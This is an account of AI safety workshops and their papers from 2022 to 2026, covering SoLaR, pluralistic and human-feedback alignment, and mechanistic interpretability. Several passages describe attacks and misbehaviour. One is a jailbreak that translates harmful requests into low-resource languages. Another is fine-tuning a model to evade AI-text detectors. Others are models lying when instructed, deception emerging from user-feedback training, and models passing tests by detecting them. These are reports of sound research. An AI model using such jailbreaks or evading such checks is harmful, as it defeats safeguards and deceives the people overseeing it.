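Alicia Parrish, Bowman and colleagues tested debate, a proposal for helping people judge answers they cannot easily check. They gave people hard reading comprehension questions along with arguments for two competing answers, one wrong. Earlier work had found that a single round of arguments did not help. Parrish and colleagues added a round of counterarguments, and people still did about as well as with no arguments. This is evidence against one short format on one kind of task, and longer debates might do better.

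Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained GPT-3 to ask a clarifying question when a request was vague and to answer directly when it was clear. This made its answers more accurate. Joel Jang and colleagues reversed the instructions in nine standard language tests, for example by asking for a wrong answer instead of a right one. People could follow the reversed instructions, but larger models did worse on them than smaller ones.

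Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar worked on detecting when a model is unsure of a free-form answer, a problem *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had called for work on. A model may wrongly look uncertain if it gives the answer "Paris" in three different wordings. Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much they varied, and this predicted the model's accuracy better than comparable methods did.

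Kevin Wang and colleagues, including Steinhardt, traced how GPT-2 small, an early and much weaker model, predicts that "Mary" comes next in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They explained this with 28 of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, and sorted the heads into seven groups by function. They believed this was the largest attempt yet to reverse-engineer a natural behavior of a language model end to end, but their own tests showed that parts of the behavior remained unexplained.

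OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, two months after the workshop's deadline for papers and nine days before the workshop itself.

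## 2023 to 2026: workshops on socially responsible language models and human values

Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR), a NeurIPS safety workshop only about language models, met in New Orleans on December 16, 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its organizers wanted to bring together researchers in safety and alignment and researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The division between these groups resembles the one between near-term and long-term safety but is not identical to it. For example, defending image classifiers against attacks is near-term safety work, but few people would call it ethics research.

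From 2024 on, several other workshops took up a question that both groups had worked on, namely whose values a model should follow.

### Three meetings of SoLaR

The 2023 NeurIPS workshop *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* lists twelve organizers: Usman Anwar, Su Lin Blodgett, Samuel Bowman, Alan Chan, Xin Chen, Yawen Duan, Kawin Ethayarajh, Jakob Foerster, Robert Kirk, David Krueger, Roberta Raileanu and Laura Ruis. Krueger had helped organize Aligned Artificial Intelligence in 2017, and he and Bowman had spoken at the ML Safety workshop in 2022. Blodgett, by contrast, worked on bias and had criticized the benchmarks that researchers use to measure it in language models. A team of twelve can cover several fields, but NeurIPS limits each workshop to eight organizers starting with the 2026 round.

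| Edition | Invited speakers | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, New Orleans, December 16, 2023 | Diyi Yang, Deborah Raji, Anton Korinek, Yejin Choi, Andy Zou, Owain Evans | David Bau, Roger Grosse, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Stella Biderman; Sara Hooker moderating |
| NeurIPS, Vancouver, December 14, 2024 | Been Kim, Zico Kolter, Rida Qadri, Peter Henderson, Hannah Rose Kirk | Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell, Jeff Clune; Jakob Foerster moderating |
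| COLM, Montreal, October 10, 2025 | Yulia Tsvetkov, David Duvenaud, Golnoosh Farnadi | |

In 2023 the organizers mixed talks on social impact and safety throughout the day. Yang opened with a talk on culture and language technology. This was followed by a short talk on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Raji then spoke about measuring real-world harms. Korinek, an economist, covered both economic disruption and alignment in one talk. Late in the afternoon, Zou presented universal jailbreaks, and Evans asked whether language models can reason without writing out their steps.

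The panelists also came from different research areas. Prabhakaran studies bias and cultural differences, Grosse works on alignment, Bau works on interpretability, and Biderman leads a group that builds open language models. NeurIPS's *Panel on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research* (2023) has no summary of the discussion, so it doesn't show whether the panelists engaged with each other's concerns.

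The 2024 panel brought together two people known for quite different worries about AI. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had been warning that people might lose control of advanced AI. Mitchell co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of large language models that dealt with present harms such as bias and environmental damage. The rest of the day mixed topics less than the 2023 workshop had. According to SoLaR's published timetable, the morning covered interpretability and robustness, along with two short talks, one on image jailbreaks and one on multilingual safety. The afternoon covered culture, law and the societal effects of AI.

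SoLaR (2024) listed thirteen topics. Nine were for all kinds of work on language models:

- security and privacy
- bias and exclusion
- how companies develop and deploy models, including the treatment of crowdworkers
- safety, robustness and alignment
- auditing, red teaming and evaluation
- risks from new kinds of input and output, such as images
- transparency and interpretability
- uses for social good, including models for languages with little training data
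- lessons from other fields

The other four topics were economic effects, risk assessment, regulation, and the concepts behind alignment and safety, and were meant for philosophers, lawyers and policy researchers. This call had much more on harm that existing systems may already be doing to people than the 2022 ML Safety call did. Its organizers did not offer a prize, as the 2022 organizers had, for explaining how a paper relates to human extinction.

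In the 2024 call for papers, the SoLaR organizers limited submissions to five pages and encouraged authors to add a statement on social impact. Scientific papers could not have been formally published before, but position and policy papers could already have been published outside the main machine learning venues. The workshop's 2024 and 2025 pages don't list submission totals, so it is hard to tell how selective it was.

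The third edition moved to the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), which is not one of the three conferences covered here. The workshop's page reused nearly all of the 2024 call and did not explain the move (SoLaR, 2025). One obvious attraction is that everyone at COLM works on language models. Duvenaud, who had helped organize the Barcelona reliability workshop and Aligned AI, gave a talk titled "Alignment is Not Enough", about institutions and states that seek power once AI is very capable. Abuse of power by institutions is an old concern in AI ethics, so his subject shows how far the two agendas can overlap.

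It is unclear whether SoLaR has a 2026 edition. The workshop is not on Neu and Paquette's list of ICML workshops or the preliminary list for NeurIPS in December. COLM (2026) set aside October 9 for workshops in San Francisco.

### Papers from both sides

Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach won the best-paper award in 2023 for a study that concerned both fairness and security. They translated harmful English requests into languages with little training text and sent them to GPT-4. The model gave usable help 79% of the time, which matched or beat the best jailbreaks then known. Translation into more common languages worked much less often. Companies had done most of their safety training in English and a few other major languages. Yong and colleagues pointed out that the shortage of training data had previously hurt mainly the people who speak the neglected languages, but now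 anyone with a free translation service could exploit it, which created a security risk for everyone.

Psychologists have found that people tend to see socially dominant groups as more varied than subordinate ones. Messi Lee, Calvin Lai and Jacob Montgomery tested ChatGPT for the same bias by having it write many texts about Americans of different races and genders, then comparing how similar the texts about each group were. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were consistently more alike than texts about White Americans. Texts about women were also more alike than texts about men, but this difference was small and only mattered among Hispanic Americans. Reviewers who check one text at a time would miss this kind of bias, because a story about a Hispanic character may be unobjectionable on its own even if the program gives most of its Hispanic characters similar lives.

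James Campbell, Phillip Guo and Richard Ren worked on honesty, a central subject in alignment. When a model gives a false answer, it may not know the truth, or it may know the truth and state something else. They instructed Llama-2-70b-chat, a model from Meta, to lie, and then looked for the parts of the network responsible. They used three methods:

- *Probing* trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, to find out where in the network the relevant information is readable.
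- *Patching* replaces activations from a run in which the model lies with activations from a run in which it is honest, to see which replacements change the answer.
- *Concept erasure* removes a piece of information from the activations and tests whether the behavior changes.

All three pointed to the same five layers. Campbell and colleagues got the lying model to answer honestly by intervening on 46 attention heads, fewer than 1% of the total, and this worked across four prompts and six sets of questions. However, the model was lying because they had told it to. A model that had learned in training that some lies earn a higher reward might produce them differently, and those 46 heads might play little part.

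Charlotte Nicks, Eric Mitchell and colleagues tested programs that detect machine-written text, which some schools use to catch cheating. They fine-tuned a small Llama-2 model using a detector's rating of how human a text seems as the reward, while keeping the model close to its original behavior. The usual measure of such a detector is the probability that it ranks a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After less than a day of training, the score of one OpenAI detector fell from 0.84 to 0.62, while the model's command of ordinary English hardly suffered. When they let the model drift further from its original behavior, the score fell to 0.30, which means the detector usually ranked human text as more machine-like than the model's. The fine-tuned model also fooled detectors that had not been used in its training. Goodfellow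 had warned in 2017 that an agent would find the errors in any learned score it maximizes, and Nicks and colleagues deliberately used this effect against a product already in use.

Two more papers from that year show why each side needs to know about the other's work. Both are about *unlearning*, which means removing something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Yuanshun Yao, Xiaojun Xu and Yang Liu proposed using it to align language models because it needs only examples of bad behavior, which cost less to collect than examples of good behavior. Swanand Kadhe and colleagues examined another form, which divides the training data among several models and combines their answers, so that engineers can delete a person's data by retraining only the model that used it. They found that this can make a system less fair, and proposed corrections to apply afterwards. Their result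 doesn't necessarily apply to Yao and colleagues' method, but it is a good reason to test whether removing dangerous behavior makes a model treat some users worse.

At the 2025 meeting, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues said that training models to refuse generally makes them less capable (abstract in SoLaR's *Accepted Papers*). As an alternative, they added a special warning symbol to the model's vocabulary and trained the model to insert it into its reply whenever the reply is harmful or about to become so.

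### A map of 3,550 papers

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety to measure how far apart the two fields are. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings since 2018 of FAccT (937 papers), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES (833), a conference on AI, ethics and society. No peer-reviewed conference is exclusively about AI safety, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took 383 safety papers from their own earlier review and added 1,397 by 35 organizations and various individual researchers, including papers from the ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS.

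This difference in sources may help explain the divide. Ethics researchers turned their workshop series on fairness into a conference, while safety researchers kept meeting in workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Each group therefore had its own reviewers and audience.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh first used software to find the words typical of ethics papers and of safety papers, and to measure how similar the papers' titles and abstracts are in meaning. They then listed 60 risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them went through the titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three risks, once from its own field's list and once from both lists combined. An ethics paper that fits a risk on the safety list is evidence of overlap. They highlighted seven concerns that the two fields share but usually approach differently.

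| Shared concern | Emphasis in ethics | Emphasis in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can explain | Explanations that people affected by a decision can use | Understanding, monitoring and controlling the model |
| Badly specified requirements | Misunderstandings between people and systems | Systems that don't do what designers intended |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Capabilities, robustness and misuse |
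| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability |
| Undisclosed training data | Copyright, and illegal or abusive content | Memorization and generalization |
| Distribution shift | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands, and lately jailbreaks | Jailbreaks and poisoned data |

Only ethics researchers paid much attention to conflicts between different people's values, environmental inequality, management of workers by algorithm, data collection without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. Safety researchers were the only ones who dealt much with outsiders tampering with an agent's reward, unsafe exploration, systems that improve themselves, collusion between agents, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers also often involve affected people in their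 studies, which safety researchers almost never do.

The two sets of abstracts have become more similar over the years, mostly because safety papers have moved toward ethics. This shift fits with the growth of workshops like SoLaR but doesn't show that the workshops caused it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggested a more mundane explanation for the latest years, that researchers now write with the same AI tools and so sound more alike.

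The study has weaknesses that affect its main result. One person did all the annotation, and another might have drawn the line between shared and separate concerns elsewhere. Comparing two whole conferences with a chosen set of laboratories may also exaggerate the differences, because a laboratory's papers reflect its own agenda. The design also puts every paper in one field or the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a recent attempt to bring social science into safety research. That work is probably the most similar to SoLaR's.

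### What the map implies for a joint workshop

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh described four ways the two fields deal with each other. The fields may try to discredit each other, refuse to discuss their differences, or share a venue while talking past each other. Typical signs of the third are parallel tracks that never meet and panels where each side presents its priorities but nobody asks hard questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the fourth, "critical bridging", in which people state openly where they disagree and work together on shared problems.

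By this standard, SoLaR's two tracks are a mixed case. In SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025), the organizers told authors that a paper suitable for FAccT or AIES would also suit the sociotechnical track, which had its own reviewers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from the same two conferences. But the organizers divided the tracks by method rather than by the concern a paper addressed. Experiments on racial bias and on jailbreaks would both go to the technical track, while philosophical papers about alignment and about labor markets would both go to the sociotechnical track.

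It also makes sense to have separate reviewers for each field, because someone who reviews machine learning experiments may reject a legal analysis because it has no experiments, and a lawyer can't easily judge a proof. The workshop can still group talks by shared problem, so that a morning on benchmarks, for example, has speakers from both fields.

In a SoLaR 2023 paper, Florian Dorner and colleagues gave language models personality tests designed for people. The models often agreed with both a statement such as "I am introverted" and its opposite, which people seldom do, so their scores don't mean the same thing as a person's. This matters equally to ethics researchers who use questionnaires to measure prejudice and to safety researchers who use them to measure a model's desire for power, because both need to know whether a model's answers about itself predict its behavior.

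One objection is that the divide isn't mainly about research problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledged that the fields also compete for money and public attention, that their researchers may hold incompatible political and moral views, and that companies that want to look responsible can use cooperation as cover. A shared session on benchmarks will not settle whether a foundation should fund work on discrimination in hiring or on systems that might escape human control. But a one-day workshop can achieve the more modest aim of keeping the two groups from solving the same technical problem twice.

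### Learning from people who disagree

The most striking overlap in the mapping study among ways of reducing risk was the effort to understand and learn human values and preferences. Three workshops or workshop series at the three conferences were devoted entirely to this subject. SoLaR could be counted as a fourth, since Choi's 2023 talk there dealt partly with models that serve people with different values.

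| Workshop | Conference | Organizers |
|---|---|---|
| Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment | ICML 2024 | Thomas Kleine Buening, Harshit Sikchi, Christos Dimitrakakis, Scott Niekum, Constantin Rothkopf, Aadirupa Saha, Lirong Xia |
| Pluralistic Alignment | NeurIPS 2024 | Mitchell Gordon, Caglar Gulcehre, He He, Moksh Jain, Dongyeop Kang, Maarten Sap, Mikhail Terekhov, Ruyuan Wan, Amy Zhang |
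| Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment | ICLR 2025 | Antoine Bosselut, Joyce Chai, Reshmi Ghosh, Marti Hearst, Furong Huang, Tiffany Knearem, Yang Li, Michael Xieyang Liu, Ziqiao Ma, Tanu Mitra, Andrés Monroy-Hernández, Hua Shen, Dawn Song, Sherry Wu, Diyi Yang |
| Models of Human Feedback, second edition | ICML 2025 | Belen Martin Urcelay, Micah Carroll, Maria Teresa Parreira, Thomas Kleine Buening, Andreas Krause, Anca Dragan |
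| Pluralistic Alignment | ICML 2026 | JinYeong Bak, Kshitish Ghate, Liwei Jiang, Yohan Jo, Dongyeop Kang, Maarten Sap, Taylor Sorensen, Ruyuan Wan, Amy Zhang |

The organizers of *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, an ICML workshop in Vienna, objected that most alignment methods depend on "highly questionable assumptions" about what feedback means, for instance that people choose rationally and all want the same things. Harshit Sikchi, who announced the workshop on a mailing list in May 2024, listed three questions for discussion: how to model human feedback, how to learn from people who differ, and how to keep a system aligned when the model of human behavior is wrong. Skalse and Abate had analyzed the last question mathematically at the ML Safety workshop in 2022.

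Developers usually align a language model by having people compare pairs of replies, much as Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of clips to teach a robot to do a backflip. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short reply and 40% a detailed one. A reward model fitted as if all the choices came from one person, with some random variation, will score short replies slightly higher. The language model then learns to give short replies to everybody, including the 40% who prefer detailed ones.

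Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one reply to another. If 60 of every 100 people prefer short replies and gain 1 each from getting one, while the other 40 gain 5 each from a detailed reply, then giving everyone short replies produces a total benefit of 60 and giving everyone detailed ones produces 200. The developers would collect the same data if all 100 people gained equally from getting the reply they prefer.

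With three options, it may be impossible to represent the group by a score at all. Imagine three people who rank a brief, a friendly and a detailed reply as follows:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brief | Friendly | Detailed |
| B | Friendly | Detailed | Brief |
| C | Detailed | Brief | Friendly |

Two of the three prefer brief to friendly, two prefer friendly to detailed, and two prefer detailed to brief. No reward model can assign scores that agree with all three majorities, because brief would have to score higher than itself. People who study voting have known about this problem since the eighteenth century, which is why specialists in collective choice can help with it. One such specialist, Ariel Procaccia of Harvard, spoke in Vienna. Hadfield-Menell also spoke, and Krueger was on the panel (ICML, 2024).

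SoLaR had already received papers on these questions. In 2023 Dongyoung Go, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues replaced a single overall judgment of each reply with several simpler ones. A language model rated each reply on features people can understand, and the researchers estimated from human choices how much each feature counts. If a system trained this way starts to flatter its users, a developer can look up which feature is responsible. The method was harder to exploit than an ordinary reward model, but it still produces one set of weights for everybody.

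Developers increasingly use a language model instead of people to compare the replies, which is cheaper but assumes that the model chooses as people would. In a paper at the same workshop, Mengxin Wang tested this assumption with the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risk. In its classic version, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences are inconsistent under the standard theory of rational choice, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. GPT-3.5 was also inconsistent, but in the opposite direction. A developer who assumed that raters choose rationally would therefore be wrong about both people and GPT-3.5, and replacing people with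 GPT-3.5 would introduce a new error.

The *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*, held at ICML in 2025, had almost entirely new organizers, who wanted to bring in behavioral psychology and economics. The speakers included Gillian Hadfield, who had compared reward functions with incomplete contracts at the Aligned AI workshop in 2017. ICML did not host a third edition in 2026.

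### One model for many values

Pluralistic alignment starts from the same disagreement between people, but it aims to build systems that take account of conflicting values, which requires more than a better average. The *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* at NeurIPS lists more than 40 papers for its first meeting, in December 2024. Smitha Milli, who had helped organize the third reliability workshop, co-authored two of them.

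Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment over Time*, argued that a system that makes many decisions should be judged on the whole series. For example, if a program plans dinners for a family of five, and three members want pasta and two want fish, a majority vote each evening always leads to pasta. Over ten dinners, the program could instead serve pasta six times and fish four times. Klassen and colleagues called reflecting different people's values at different times *temporal pluralism*, and suggested adapting an existing method for measuring fairness over time. The program needs a record of whose preferences it has already met, as the water truck did in Skalse and Abate's 2022 problem. Taking turns doesn't work for a decision made only once, such as whether to build a dam.

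Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the mapping study, warned in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024) of "pluralistic value-washing", in which companies call their systems pluralistic without making them so. For instance, a chatbot may let users pick from ten tones of voice but still apply one moral view to every question about family or religion. She proposed that developers use "value cards" to document what kind of pluralism their system has. She also argued that there is no single correct way to build a pluralistic system, and that insisting on pluralism as a universal good contradicts pluralism itself. Developers who accept this still have to choose a design, and a value card would show what they chose but wouldn't justify it.

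The hardest question is where pluralism should stop. In their call for papers, the organizers of the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop (2026) asked how to handle a system that represents values some cultural groups find offensive. The best paper at SoLaR in 2023, by Yong and colleagues, treated it as a failure that GPT-4 refused a dangerous request in English but answered it in another language. A pluralist would agree if the request was for help with a crime, but might want the answer to a question about raising children to vary from place to place. Somebody has to decide which questions should get the same answer everywhere, and people disagree about that too. The organizers invited papers on democratic processes for such decisions, as well as on philosophy, learning algorithms, interface design and methods for reaching consensus.

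The organizers scheduled that meeting for July 11, 2026, in Seoul, with Kasirzadeh among the speakers. They received so many submissions that they required every paper to have an author willing to review. Four of the nine organizers had also run the 2024 workshop. The subject has spread to conferences on language processing. ACL (2026) announced a workshop on pluralistic values for November in Zhuhai, China, and another, PANDORA, is due to meet in Budapest in late October. In PANDORA's *Call for Papers*, the organizers wrote that disagreement between the people who label data often reflects different cultures and experiences, not just noise.

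### When people adapt too

Most of this work treats human values as fixed and studies how a machine can learn them. ICLR's workshop *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* instead presents alignment as a continuing process in which people and AI systems both adapt. For example, a doctor who works with a diagnostic program learns which of its warnings to ignore, while the program's developers learn from her corrections. Testing the program alone would reveal little about how well the doctor diagnoses patients with it.

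The difficulty with this view is that people's adaptation can be a success or a failure. Satisfaction with an assistant may rise from 5 to 8 out of 10 because the assistant has improved, because users have learned to ask better questions, or because they now expect less. Krueger and colleagues had shown the danger in their simulated news feed, where systems learned to predict readers better but also changed the readers' interests more. A short talk at SoLaR in 2024 was titled "Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback". If a system can change what people want, matching what they want is not enough to show that it serves them.

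An organizer could respond that this is why researchers should study both directions, since anyone who assumes fixed values won't notice the change. That is reasonable, but researchers would still need a standard for good adaptation that doesn't depend only on how satisfied people are afterwards. The doctor's case is easier than most because patients' later health provides such a standard, while nothing comparable exists for an assistant that gives advice about politics or friendship.

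*Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) proposed another workshop on the subject in December 2025, with more emphasis on design and evaluation. NeurIPS has accepted two workshops with closely related titles for December 2026: Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems in Sydney and Human-AI Coevolution in Atlanta.

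## 2024 to 2026: the mechanistic interpretability workshops

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behavior from its internal weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), whereas the workshops on human values mostly judged a system by what it does and how people respond to it. Looking inside the network matters for safety because a model may do well on a test because it has learned to be honest or because it has detected that it is being tested. The workshop series began at ICML in Vienna on July 27, 2024, and continued at NeurIPS in San Diego on December 7, 2025, and at ICML in Seoul in July 2026.

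| Meeting | Organizers | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | Fazl Barez, Mor Geva, Lawrence Chan, Atticus Geiger, Kayo Yin, Neel Nanda, Max Tegmark | Over 140 submissions, 93 accepted papers, $1,750 in prizes |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Julius Adebayo, Andy Arditi, Fazl Barez, Lawrence Chan, Atticus Geiger, Stefan Heimersheim, Andrew Lee, Neel Nanda, Anna Soligo, Martin Wattenberg, Sarah Wiegreffe, Kayo Yin | Over 600 attendees |
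| ICML 2026 | Andrew Lee, Ivan Arcuschin Moreno | One of 44 workshops that Neu and Paquette chose from 247 proposals |

The Vienna workshop's site, ICML (2024), lists the accepted papers and prizes. The site for the next meeting, NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025), gives the number of submissions to Vienna. Based on these figures, the organizers accepted at most two-thirds of the submissions. Five of the seven Vienna organizers also worked on the San Diego meeting, for which the NeurIPS program lists twelve organizers.

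The attendance figure comes from *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for Seoul. It is about six times the attendance at Safe Machine Learning in 2019. Their conference page doesn't list the number of papers or attendees for Seoul itself.

### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a set of components inside a network that together produce a particular behavior. Kevin Wang and colleagues' 2022 study of how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" is a good example of how researchers find one. They wanted to know which of the model's 144 attention heads produce the answer "Mary". The basic procedure is activation patching, which Campbell and colleagues later used on a lying model. It goes like this (the numbers are invented):

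1. Choose a measure, such as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". For this sentence it is +4.
2. Write a second sentence that differs in one respect. If Mary gives the drink, the right answer is "John", and the measure is −4.
3. Run the model on the second sentence and record the output of every head.
4. Run it on the original sentence again, but replace the output of one head with the recorded one. Suppose the measure falls to +1.
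5. Divide the change by the largest change expected. Here that is (4 − 1) / (4 − (−4)), or 37.5%.
6. Repeat this for the other heads, then look for earlier heads that supply the important ones with information.

Replacing a head's output tests whether that output affects what the model does. The output may contain the information that John appears twice, but if no later part of the model uses that information, replacing the output changes nothing.

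Wang and colleagues used a more refined version of the method. In the circuit they found, some heads detect that one name occurs twice, others pass this information to the end of the sentence, and a last group copies the name that was not repeated. To check the whole explanation, they disabled everything outside the circuit's 28 heads. The circuit alone reproduced 87% of the model's average preference for the right name.

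To their surprise, switching off the heads that did most of the copying reduced the preference by only about 5%, because other heads took over. This is a general problem for the method. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, replacing one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Aaron Mueller received an honorable mention in Vienna for a paper on this weakness. He also pointed out that head A may affect head B, and B the answer, even though changing A does not change the answer.

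### More features than dimensions

Circuits process features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This makes circuits harder to study than if each neuron stood for one feature.

The smallest example has three features in two dimensions. Each feature is an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. The network adds the arrows of the features that are present and reads each feature by measuring how far the sum points in that feature's direction.

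| Features present | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If any reading above zero counts as "present", the network is right in the first two rows and wrong in the last. Superposition therefore works well as long as few features occur together. But the features interfere with each other, since adding B to an input halves the reading of A. *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a participant's notes on the San Diego meeting, reports that one paper there showed that adversarial attacks systematically exploit this interference. This would help explain why an attack on one model often works on another.

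Many researchers separate the features again with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions and represents each activation as a sum of only a few of them. The organizers in Vienna wrote that they were particularly excited about such work. Researchers can't easily tell whether these directions are the right ones, because nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who also received an honorable mention, got around this problem by studying models trained on records of chess and Othello games. Chess has an obvious list of things a good model should represent, such as a knight on a particular square, so they could count how many an autoencoder recovered.

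### Three prizes in Vienna

Xinting Huang, Madhur Panwar, Navin Goyal and Michael Hahn won second prize and $500 for *InversionView*, according to Saarland University's *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024). *InversionView* proposes that an activation contains whatever is common to all the inputs that would produce nearly the same activation. Suppose a model is adding 483 and 215, and the other inputs that give nearly the same activation at some point include 391 + 304 and 562 + 127. The hundreds digits differ between these inputs but always add up to 6, so the activation encodes their sum and not the separate digits.

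Nobody can try every possible input, so Huang and colleagues trained a decoder model to generate inputs that fit a given activation. They applied the method to small models and versions of GPT-2, and could read off which words had appeared, how often a certain character had occurred, and more abstract knowledge about the subject of a sentence. They then checked by intervention that the models used this information.

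The usual alternative is probing, which can only find what the researcher thought to look for. The decoder's examples may reveal something unexpected, but a person has to spot the pattern in them. The decoder may also fail to generate inputs that would have contradicted the pattern.

Kiho Park and colleagues won the first prize, $1,000, for work on how language models arrange concepts. Earlier work had represented each pair of opposites, such as male and female, as a direction in the space of activations, but a concept like "animal" has no opposite. Park and colleagues extended the theory so that such a concept has its own vector, and a set such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile forms the corners of a simplex, which for four members is a tetrahedron. They also proved that a general concept should be perpendicular to the differences between its subtypes, so moving a text from "mammal" toward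 "bird" should not change how much it is about animals.

They checked this on Google's Gemma model with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that sorts words into categories. Right angles are weak evidence by themselves, because almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The proof is stronger evidence than the measured angles, but it assumes that models represent concepts as directions.

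The third prize went to Claudia Shi and colleagues, who tested whether published circuits are what researchers claim. A circuit should preserve the model's behavior, the rest of the model should not be able to produce that behavior without it, and it should contain no unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues turned these requirements into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits, including the one Wang and colleagues had found. The circuits deliberately built into models passed, while those discovered in trained models met the requirements to varying degrees.

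### Was it the first?

Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, announced the Vienna meeting as the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability. He also called it a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy.

However, ICML had hosted workshops on interpretability for years. *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* records a meeting in New York on June 23, 2016, the same day as the first Reliable Machine Learning workshop. Percy Liang helped organize the Reliable Machine Learning workshop and spoke at the interpretability one, for which ICML lists Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney as organizers. Another workshop that day was on visualizing neural networks. Kim also co-organized an interpretability workshop at NIPS that December. The ICML series reached its fifth edition in 2020, with Kim and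 Varshney still among the organizers, according to *5th ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* by Weller, Xiang and colleagues.

Nanda's claim is therefore right only if mechanistic interpretability is distinguished from interpretability in general. The earlier organizers were interested in whether a person can follow a model's decisions. Their topics included algorithms that are interpretable from the start, and the 2017 abstract for ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* adds ways to quantify interpretability and the psychology of human concepts. If a bank used a network to decide on loans, for example, a participant in 2016 might have replaced the network with a short list of rules, or shown the applicant which facts counted most. A participant in Vienna would have looked for the components that compare income with debt, and changed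 their activations to see if the decision changed.

The older calls covered explanations of finished black-box models, so many Vienna papers would have fit their wording. The attempt to recover the algorithm itself was new, with intervention as the normal standard of proof. The audience had also changed, since an explanation of 28 attention heads does not help someone who has been refused a loan. The two traditions have since moved closer, and Kim gave a keynote in San Diego.

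There is good evidence that the field was active before it had a workshop. The Vienna call cites work on circuits from 2020, and the first meeting attracted over 140 submissions, which would be unlikely for a completely new subject. But ICML's chairs look for emerging topics, so the acceptance of a workshop is weaker evidence of the field's legitimacy than Nanda suggested. The organizers wrote that much of the work took place in separate circles in industry and academia, each with slightly different terms and notation.

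Clearer signs came in 2025, when Ziyu Yao NLP Lab's *ICML 2025 Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models* (2025) introduced newcomers to the field at the main conference. In September, a peer-reviewed journal published a long survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who work at several AI companies, nonprofits and universities. Recruitment was no longer a worry by then. A panelist at ICML's Actionable Interpretability workshop that summer joked that nobody needed convincing to join the field, according to *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science* (2025).

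### What the organizers asked for

The Vienna call had six headings:

- new techniques, and ways to evaluate existing ones
- exploratory analysis of components and circuits, in the manner of biology
- superposition and how to decode it
- applications to real problems such as jailbreaks and false answers
- larger models and less dependence on slow human labor
- basic science, including whether features and circuits are the right concepts

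The organizers also wanted negative results, software, tutorials and position papers. David Bau and Asma Ghandeharioun gave talks in Vienna, and Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, spoke remotely. Nanda had announced Steinhardt as a speaker too, but the final timetable lists no talk by him.

The San Diego organizers stressed how authors should present their results. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), they welcomed replications, critiques, and inconclusive papers whose weaknesses were stated openly. They said they would reject any paper that played down an important limitation, and that reviewers would judge reproducibility. Such caution is unusual in a workshop call, but it fits a field in which an explanation can look convincing and be wrong. The Vienna organizers had already asked how to avoid such "interpretability illusions".

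The Seoul call covered much the same subjects but changed which papers were eligible. The Vienna organizers had refused papers already accepted by a conference or journal, but the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) welcomed papers from ICML's main track. A paper count for Seoul would therefore not be comparable with the 93 in Vienna.

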